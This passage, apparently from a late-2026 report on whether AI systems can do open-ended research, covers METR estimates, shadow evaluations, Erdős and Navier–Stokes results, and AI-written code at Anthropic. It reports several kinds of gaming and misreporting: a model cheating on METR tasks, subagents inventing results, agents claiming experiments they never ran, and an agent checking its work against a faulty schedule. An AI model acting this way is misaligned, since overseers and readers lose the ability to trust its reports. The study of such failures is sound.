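Leaving out the runs where the model cheated removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer like doing the work. Counting them as failures probably gives the fairest estimate of how much usable work the model did under METR's instructions, but it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had tried.

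METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

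### What a fixed score leaves out

Models that pass expert exams often succeed at research tasks with a fixed score, especially when the work is engineering and the feedback is quick. But the task designers have already chosen the problem and the measure of success, so the agent doesn't have to check whether a better score means a better result. FrontierScience and the machine-learning tasks also leave out laboratory work, where an experiment can take months and fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

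The need for a score also affects which tasks get into a benchmark. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it favours clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that make up real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents* (2025) notes that a program could score every task in METR's original collection, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and strengthens whatever led to success. Automatic scoring therefore makes a task easy to test and train for, so models are likely to improve faster on benchmarks than on work that can't be scored automatically.

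METR's November assessment gives some evidence of this gap. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two tasks, and METR's staff may be unusually hard to please about evaluations. But the people who might use a piece of research usually decide what it is worth. Shadow evaluations, in which researchers grade an agent's work on the question of their own unpublished paper, rely on the same kind of judgement.

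## Can AI systems carry out open-ended AI research?

Researchers usually judge each other's work through peer review. A conference sends each paper to a few people in the field, who score it and recommend whether to accept it. In 2025, AI systems from two companies wrote papers that passed peer review.

Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are smaller meetings held alongside the main conference, usually with a lower bar for acceptance. One paper scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that ACL, a language-technology conference, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi for the main conference. People helped prepare that manuscript,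 review it internally and answer the reviewers.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) argues that getting an AI-generated paper accepted is weak evidence of research ability. Generating a paper is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the one that gets in. If a weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits twenty has an 88% chance of at least one success. Selective reporting is less of a concern for the AI Scientist-v2 result because the team disclosed all three submissions, though that count leaves out any drafts the team dropped before submitting.

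Reviewers' decisions also depend partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. For example, if each committee accepted 250 of 1,000 papers and 125 were accepted by both, each would have accepted 125 that the other rejected. They would disagree on 250 papers, or a quarter of the total, compared with about 375 if they had chosen at random. Acceptance is therefore more informative than a random draw, but a single acceptance is only weak evidence about the system that wrote the paper.

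### How a shadow evaluation works

Kirgis and colleagues wanted graders who knew the research question well and a question whose answer wasn't online. Their method, the shadow evaluation, has three steps:

1. The authors of an unpublished paper write down its central question, without hinting at promising approaches.
2. An agent works on the question and writes its own paper, without access to theirs.
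3. The authors grade the agent's paper as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a team including David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, is about the "personas" of language models, meaning stable patterns of behaviour such as cheerfulness or caution. Further training can push a model towards a trait, and the resulting change in its weights, or internal numbers, can be treated as a direction in space. The agent had to test whether such directions can be used to measure, combine and control traits, and whether they affect some behaviour it had not trained the model to show.

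The second paper, from a team including Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, is about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data. These models can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the data change harmlessly. It also had to make use of something specific to this kind of model.

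The agent was Claude Opus 4.8, running in the OpenClaw harness. For each question, it had a virtual computer, full web access, $3,000 in credit for model use and separate credit for GPUs. It could start subagents, including one that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form, and send drafts to three outside AI review tools.

Kirgis and colleagues stepped in three times. They patched a bug in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a rewrite because the first versions were hard to follow.

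### The authors' verdict

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Nguyen mainly objected to the agent's logic. The agent had tried several signals from inside the model, found that none beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. From his own experience, Nguyen agreed that those signals don't work, but he called the general conclusion "a huge leap". The agent fell back on an alarm that used only the model's predictions. Nguyen considered this alarm either identical to one published method or part of another. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.76 on artificial data but only 0.60 on real data.

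Africa thought that the agent had picked its personality traits by hand and measured them in a potentially circular way. It trained a model on text typical of a trait, then scored the model by counting words typical of that trait. But he found it significant that the agent had made a model adopt a style like that of misaligned models without the harmful behaviour that other researchers had led him to expect.

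The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and got their outside reviews through the web and email. When four rented machines kept crashing in the TabPFN run, the agent traced the problem to a missing system directory and fixed it. When a repeat experiment later seemed to overturn the run's negative result, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators surveyed had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they couldn't resolve.

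Kirgis and colleagues also found no sign that the agents hid or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. Subagents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

### Five ways the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents had poor judgement about what makes research publishable. In the TabPFN run, the agent relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data and brought in real ones only at the end, to support what it had already concluded.
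- They did not respond creatively when a design failed. Africa noticed that the hypotheses in the Personas run became narrower and less interesting as the agent discarded each one. When AI reviewers attacked the basis of a paper, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims.
- They didn't start over. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within fourteen hours. It had more than a hundred hours left but never tried a fundamentally different one.
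- They misjudged their resources. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent.
- They lost track of instructions. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration, in line with the rules, but settled on a method after five. Both papers also ran past the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

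The agents met part of the standard for open-ended research, because they were reasonably good at choosing hypotheses. Both authors thought the initial hypotheses were sensible and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents then rejected good ideas after small, weak experiments. They tried their most ambitious idea first, so rejecting ideas this way left them with their least interesting one.

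### How much two rejections can show

Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. If agents could write an acceptable paper on 30% of such questions, they would still fail on both questions about half the time. Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median estimate was also 30%. The logs are better evidence than the scores because the same failures appeared in both runs and in the earlier pilot runs.

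The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Africa remarked that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, a complaint that an ordinary reviewer couldn't have made and that he said he would leave out of a real review. Africa and Nguyen are also co-authors of the study, and several of its leaders are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge this and say they would like researchers who disagree with them to help run future evaluations.

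Bias probably didn't decide the outcome, though. The reviewing subagent had no competing paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It also found many of the same faults, such as the hand-picked traits. One outside AI tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents gave that opinion too much weight.

The harness is a more serious concern. The OpenClaw bug forced 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time. The instructions also required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its sweeping negative conclusion.

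To check this, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly a hundred hours left. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses, which left little for testing its chosen one properly or writing the paper. It did find and use a real dataset with the right kind of change, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. This result makes a faulty harness a less likely explanation, although Kirgis and colleagues spent less time tuning this set-up than the first. They report no score from the original authors for this run.

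Both models are now out of date. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, but do not appear to have published results yet.

### Newer models on unanswered questions

The closest test of newer models is *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, chose 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. For each paper, they proposed a follow-up that nobody had published and listed the conditions it had to meet. Each of nine agents then wrote a follow-up to every paper, with no time limit. About half the tasks were exploratory, such as finding where a method fails, so the agent had to work out which experiment would answer the question. These tasks were still less open-ended than a shadow evaluation, because the agents knew all the conditions in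 advance.

None of the 135 papers met every condition. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with 11 of its 15 papers passing every integrity check. One of those 11 was also complete, but none met all of the scientists' conditions for success.

That zero makes the agents look worse than they were, because a paper failed if it missed a single item. In 128 of the papers, the problems included an inadequate version of a required file or record, such as a plan dated before the experiments. The scientific targets are more informative. More than a third of the papers met them, and 83 did not. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the items, Astra met the scientists' conditions for success on four of 15 papers.

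The grader was another AI agent, also running on GPT-6 Astra, and Astra's papers got the best scores. Bias toward its own model's papers could have distorted the ranking, but it is unlikely to explain the failures, since a biased grader would presumably have passed some of Astra's papers.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check on all 15 papers, although Kirgis and colleagues had found its conduct honest. Lee and colleagues failed a paper for any mismatch between its text and its code, deliberate or not, whereas Kirgis and colleagues looked for results that the agent had presented as better than they were. Still, 68 of the 135 papers claimed work that the agent had never completed, which would mislead a reader who can't see the logs, whatever the cause.

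Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs by hand. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to run four families of experiments in two sizes but scheduled only one size. It then wrote a program that checked for missing experimental runs against the faulty schedule instead of the original plan. The program reported that all 41 were complete, and the agent kept trusting it. In 34 of the 64 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway, much as the agents had done in the shadow evaluations.

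The same weakness appears in physics. Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 46 of 168 attempts at the research tasks in *FrontierPhysics* (2026), the best result of any system tested. Experts who read the attempts blamed the failures mainly on a lack of rigorous thinking, such as checking a result by circular reasoning, and secondly on a lack of expert intuition. Gaps in knowledge and mistakes in carrying out the work mattered less.

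Agents can also choose the research question, which goes beyond the standard for open-ended research. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five papers produced this way. Two AI models reviewed each paper twice. They rated the papers high on correctness but lower on novelty, and 19 of the 20 reviews judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. One model rated all five papers good enough for a workshop, and the other's ratings were less certain. Neither clearly recommended any of the papers for a main conference. AI models are weak judges of novelty, but their assessment is similar to what Africa and Nguyen wrote about the shadow evaluations.

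### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic has more encouraging evidence about a smaller part of research, choosing what to do next. It looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. It gave various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

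Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 moments, chance could shift either figure by eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic chose moments when it knew the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic itself says that the comparison isn't like for like. Even at these moments, Mythos Preview failed to offer something better about a third of the time.

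Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. There, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64% of the comparisons at detours and 20% elsewhere, about two thirds of a researcher's steps would have to be detours before its suggestions won half the time overall. (This is a rough estimate, since the 20% is for the models in general.)

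The second set of moments also partly addresses the worry that Claude was judging Claude, because a judge that always favoured Claude models would have favoured them there too. The judge could still have a milder bias, or favour the way newer models phrase their suggestions. The judge also had information about where the researcher's step had led, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour.

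### A lasting gap or a lagging skill?

People in AI often call this kind of judgement "research taste", meaning a sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Anthropic thinks AI systems may eventually learn it, just as they learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles.

The best evidence for this view is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which separates the choice of experiments from the coding. The model under test proposes an experiment, a second AI agent (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes and runs the code, and the first model reads the report and decides what to try next. The eight tasks come from AI development, and each allows 40 hours on one graphics chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

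They measure a model's taste by how little computing it needs to match the expert's best result. If that result took the expert 40 hours and the model matches it after 20, the model scores 2x. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the best expert attempts at this kind of work. Since December 2025, the scores of the leading models have doubled about every three months.

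However, the quality of the models' final results, compared with the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The models have mostly become quicker at reaching a good result. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to verify, and they gave the models the problem to work on.

AI systems also show signs of progress on less well-defined work. In Lee and colleagues' test, Opus 4.8 passed 60% of the items specific to each follow-up, Opus 5 passed 67% and Opus 5.5 passed 80%, all in the same harness. More reasoning also helped in the shadow evaluations, where pilot runs without it produced much worse papers.

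The best argument that the gap will last is about how models learn. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt, but a program can't score the decision to abandon a project in this way. It may take months to see whether the decision was right, and nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic includes a scenario in which more data and computing can't give models the judgement of a great researcher, and progress has to wait for a new idea, though it considers this unlikely. Models may also be poor at learning from their own experience. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models kept notes on a complex board game and played no better after 30 attempts.

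Current evidence suggests that AI systems have lagged behind experts at choosing the next experiment but are catching up where feedback is quick, and the best models may already have caught up. Agents still did badly in the newest tests at recognising that a whole project had failed. This gap may not be permanent, because the models tested span less than a year of development, which is too short a time to tell whether the skill is improving slowly or not at all.

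Much depends on whether AI can judge research reliably even when it can't produce it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the missing score, which developers could then use to train agents. Their AI reviewers correctly rejected every draft from the reviewing subagent's rounds, but all of those drafts were bad, so the reviewers may reject everything. Developers could test this by giving them a mix of strong and weak unpublished papers.

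## Have AI systems produced new results in mathematics and science?

Research by AI systems is much easier to judge in mathematics, because a program can check whether a proof is correct, even if only people can judge whether it matters. Mathematicians also keep public lists of *open problems*, questions that nobody has answered yet.

Solving an open problem is better evidence of research ability than a test score. Leaked answers and faulty answer keys can't explain the success, because nobody has the answer beforehand. A correct solution also adds new knowledge to the field, whereas GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by matching answers that the problem writers already had.

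Announcements that AI has solved an open problem leave out a lot of context. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) starts from complaints that the mathematician Terence Tao made in a lecture that year. Tao complained that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or what these cost. Solving ten problems is more impressive if the company tried twenty than if it tried two thousand. Tao also said that mathematicians may have steered the model, and that much of the solution may already have been in the literature.

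### Sixty-eight problems from Paul Erdős

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects on a website. In September 2026 the site listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved. They vary widely in difficulty. According to Bloom, many of the first ones that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

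Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems for Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark in August 2026, before any model had attempted it. He picked the problems that looked hardest and most interesting, and included only those whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

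Problem 126 concerns the number of different primes that divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair in a set of whole numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 3 and 5 give the sums 4, 6 and 8, which involve only the primes 2 and 3. Two primes is the minimum for any three different positive whole numbers. The smallest possible count for *n* numbers is *f(n)*, and the problem is to decide whether *f(n)* eventually outgrows every multiple of log *n*.

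A model gets one attempt at each problem and can spend up to $300 and 72 hours on it. It has no internet access, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. It works without human help and has to prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

Epoch AI ran five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. It proved the statement in problem 126 for $247 and disproved the one in problem 74, which is about graphs, for $218. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

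On its own, a score of two against zero could easily be luck. But Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and various changes to the set-up, and Astra solved the same two problems every time. Across all attempts it solved five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
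| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The cheaper solution to problem 1 came from the official run. Epoch AI left that solution out of the score because it didn't yet know Astra's price and had unintentionally let Astra spend more than $300.

Epoch AI also completed 172 attempts with Astra at 56 of the remaining problems, and none succeeded. All the attempts, including the successful ones, cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate about $10,000 per solution from the official run alone, and call this modest for an important open problem. A research grant could cover either amount, but a mathematician who cares about one particular problem from the list would most likely get no solution for the money.

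Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release from OpenAI. None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data recent enough to contain any of the solutions.

### What a computer check guarantees

A proof in Lean spells out every step, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Epoch AI also uses a tool called Comparator to catch cheating, such as a model changing a definition so that the statement becomes trivially true. Comparator rejects the submission unless the statement and all its definitions are identical to the originals.

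When a proof passes, the statement is true as written in Lean, unless there is a bug in the checking software. Someone still has to make sure that the Lean statement means what mathematicians intended. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on problem 741, part of which depends on the word "density". The agent disproved that part under one reading of the word and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. Both results were correct, but which of them answers Erdős's question is a matter of interpretation. (Bloom reviewed the statements that Epoch AI had AI translate into Lean for the benchmark.)

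The lack of a Lean proof is weak evidence that a result is false. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous Erdős problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could therefore find a correct argument for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money before finishing the Lean version, so the benchmark probably understates what models can do in mathematics.

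The check also doesn't measure originality. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small, overlooked change to an existing method can solve even a famous open problem. Experts need time to tell such a change from an important new idea. When they published, Adamczewski and Bloom had looked only briefly at Astra's solutions, and thought that the six solutions to problem 74 contained three different arguments.

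### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a *singularity*, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't do this, so a singularity would mean the equations stop describing real fluids at that point. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution.

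In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that an unreleased model had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations. A smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up, while its total energy stays finite. The official problem allows a force of this kind, so the proof would settle it, though it would remain unknown whether a fluid with no outside force can form a singularity.

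A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. One of OpenAI's researchers put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026).

OpenAI published more about the process than companies usually do, and its account shows that people made some of the important decisions:

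1. OpenAI chose the problems. It set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems, a few other major problems and some easier ones.
2. It gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem, so that some tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others tried to prove the opposite.
3. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, which concerned the Euler equations for fluids without friction. OpenAI then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution.
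4. It used its coding agent Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on to the others. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance.

The agents still had to find a proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a person supplied it. But people decided when to leave one problem and concentrate on another, which is similar to what the agents in the shadow evaluations did worst. The Navier–Stokes proof is therefore very strong evidence that AI can solve a hard problem, but weaker evidence that it can direct a research project.

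Mathematicians have good reason to think the proof is correct, because anyone can check the Lean version by computer. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it had been solved. NDTV Profit's *$1 Million Math Mystery Solved By 10,000 AI Agents In 88 Hours?* explains that the Clay Institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it formally recognizes a solution. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

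### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. They are better evidence of independent work than the Navier–Stokes proof because nobody redirected the agent partway through.

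OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%. This figure is rough because a family can hold several results and OpenAI chose both the problems and which results to publish. If failed attempts took as long as successful ones, the model used about 32 hours of computing per family instead of three, which is still very little.

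The claims include some of the best-known problems in mathematics:

- The Riemann hypothesis states that all the important zeros of a certain function, the zeta function, have a real part of exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model claims to rule out any zero with a real part above 7/8. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who did this would win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports.
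- The usual way to multiply two tables of numbers with *n* rows and columns takes about *n*³ steps. The best known method needed about *n* to the power 2.37, and the model claims 2.25. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, relays a comment that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice.
- The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The model claims a proof.

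The zeta result is not a clear example of what AI can do alone. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists it among the exceptions to OpenAI's fixed procedure, along with a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. People also edited the zeta paper to make it easier to read. OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can't tell how much more help the model had with these two results.

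Many, but not all, of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. According to thezvi, OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) mentions several retractions or amendments within days. The group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

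Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, and thezvi argues that many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more if the model were careless. This argument will get stronger with time, but it was weak in the first days because experts can take months to check a major result and some of the papers are very hard to read. A mathematician quoted in Information Age tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

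The 68 Erdős problems are a better check, because Bloom had chosen them before the release. Epoch AI had solved five in its own attempts by the start of September, and the total had reached 17 by the end of October. Some of the other 12 may have come from later models or from people. Still, the release settled many problems that a specialist had picked out as hard and important, not just forgotten ones.

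None of these projects tested whether a model can find a good problem. OpenAI's model, for example, started from about 4,000 questions that other people had already judged worth asking. Adamczewski and Bloom note that Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and they quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statement of a crucial lemma is often much harder than proving it.

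### Who gets the credit?

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI initially said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems in at least ten years. Experts who read the proofs told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This doesn't make the proofs wrong, but it means that the model's contribution was smaller than it first appeared.

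The reliance on earlier human work is clearer in the Navier–Stokes case. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had found a way to build a singularity from an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations. In 2023 they used this approach to produce a singularity in a version of the Euler equations. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the sum of these forces could fail to be smooth, and the Millennium problem requires a smooth force. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work and overcame this remaining obstacle. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

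The dispute involves Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems, and announced their results about 12 hours before OpenAI did. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that any of its researchers or agents saw the work before it was released. It says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. It also points out that the two Euler proofs differ and settle different versions of the problem.

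OpenAI acknowledges that it started because of a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Even a vague rumour like this is useful, because it suggests that a problem is ready to be solved and worth a few million dollars of computing. Tao warned, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), that such races could lead mathematicians to stop sharing promising ideas. As The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out, a formal check, such as one in Lean, can establish whether a proof is right but not where its ideas came from.

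In the Navier–Stokes case, mathematicians posed the problem and developed the approach, OpenAI's staff chose where to use the computing power, the agents found the missing step, and Astra wrote the Lean proof. "AI solved it" is a fair description of the missing step, which was very hard, but it leaves out much of the research.

The same approach is useful in the laboratory sciences, which have no equivalent of Lean. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then asked how much of the discovery was Claude's (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). A research group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

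If the group is right, the enzymes may be just as real and interesting, but Claude started from findings it had received, and its contribution would be whatever it added to them. To measure that contribution, an outsider would need to know what the group had established, what it told Claude and when, and which later experiments were Claude's idea. Without such a record, the case is weak evidence that AI can make a discovery in biology by itself.

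An earlier case has a clearer record. *AI mirrors experimental science* (Penadés, Gottweis et al., 2025) describes a test of Google's AI co-scientist, a system of agents that proposes hypotheses. Biologists at Imperial College London had studied how certain pieces of DNA spread to so many species of bacteria. Their experiments, unpublished at the time, showed that the DNA travels in shells it makes itself but borrows tails from different viruses, and that the tail determines which bacteria it can enter. They asked the co-scientist the same question without telling it the result, and its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding.

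The experiments had confirmed the idea without any help from the AI system, so the evidence for it did not depend on Google. However, the same laboratory had published a paper in 2023 on how these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The co-scientist still had to work out that the pieces could use tails from viruses of different species, which is a real step but a much smaller one than the whole discovery.

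### What scientists hand over

Famous cases are weak evidence of how most scientists use AI. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of about 207,000 research sessions. In those sessions, scientists relied heavily on AI for data analysis and seldom used it to generate hypotheses.

This pattern fits the evidence that models are better at carrying out research than at deciding what to research, but doesn't prove that they are. Scientists may come up with hypotheses themselves because they enjoy doing so, already have more ideas than they can test, or don't trust a model's suggestions. Data analysis is also easier to hand over because a scientist can rerun the code and check the result the same day, while it can take months of laboratory work to find out that a hypothesis is bad.

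## How much of the work of building new AI models do AI systems do?

AI companies use their own models for much more than data analysis. Citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. We can't easily tell how much of the whole job this covers, because nearly all the evidence comes from what CSET calls patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. The companies also count different things, such as lines of code, hours or tasks, which is why Claude can write over 90% of Anthropic's code but "lead" only 26% of its research and development.

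### The share of code that Claude writes

Before Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's code. The share was over 80% in May 2026. In September 2026, according to the filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the codebase.

The last two figures may not be comparable. The 80% is the share of lines merged into Anthropic's production code that the company can attribute to Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* explains that the company's leaders were already estimating 90% or more at the time, but their estimates included scripts and experimental code. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes.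 Anthropic also doesn't state in the filing how much of Claude's code goes into use without human edits. The figure comes from Anthropic's internal records, and the company warns investors that outsiders haven't verified several of its operating metrics.

Even an accurate figure for the share of code Claude writes doesn't show how much of engineers' old work it has taken over. Suppose an engineer used to write 1,000 lines a week. Claude's share is 90% if it now writes 900 of those lines, but also if the engineer still writes all 1,000 and Claude adds 9,000 lines of extra tests, charts and small tools. In the second case, Claude has taken over none of the old work. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would become less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. That guess is a year old and was about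 weaker models, but the same share could still describe either case.

Extra code can also be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it without Claude.

### Code volume per engineer

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives an average of more than 45 times the 2024 level.

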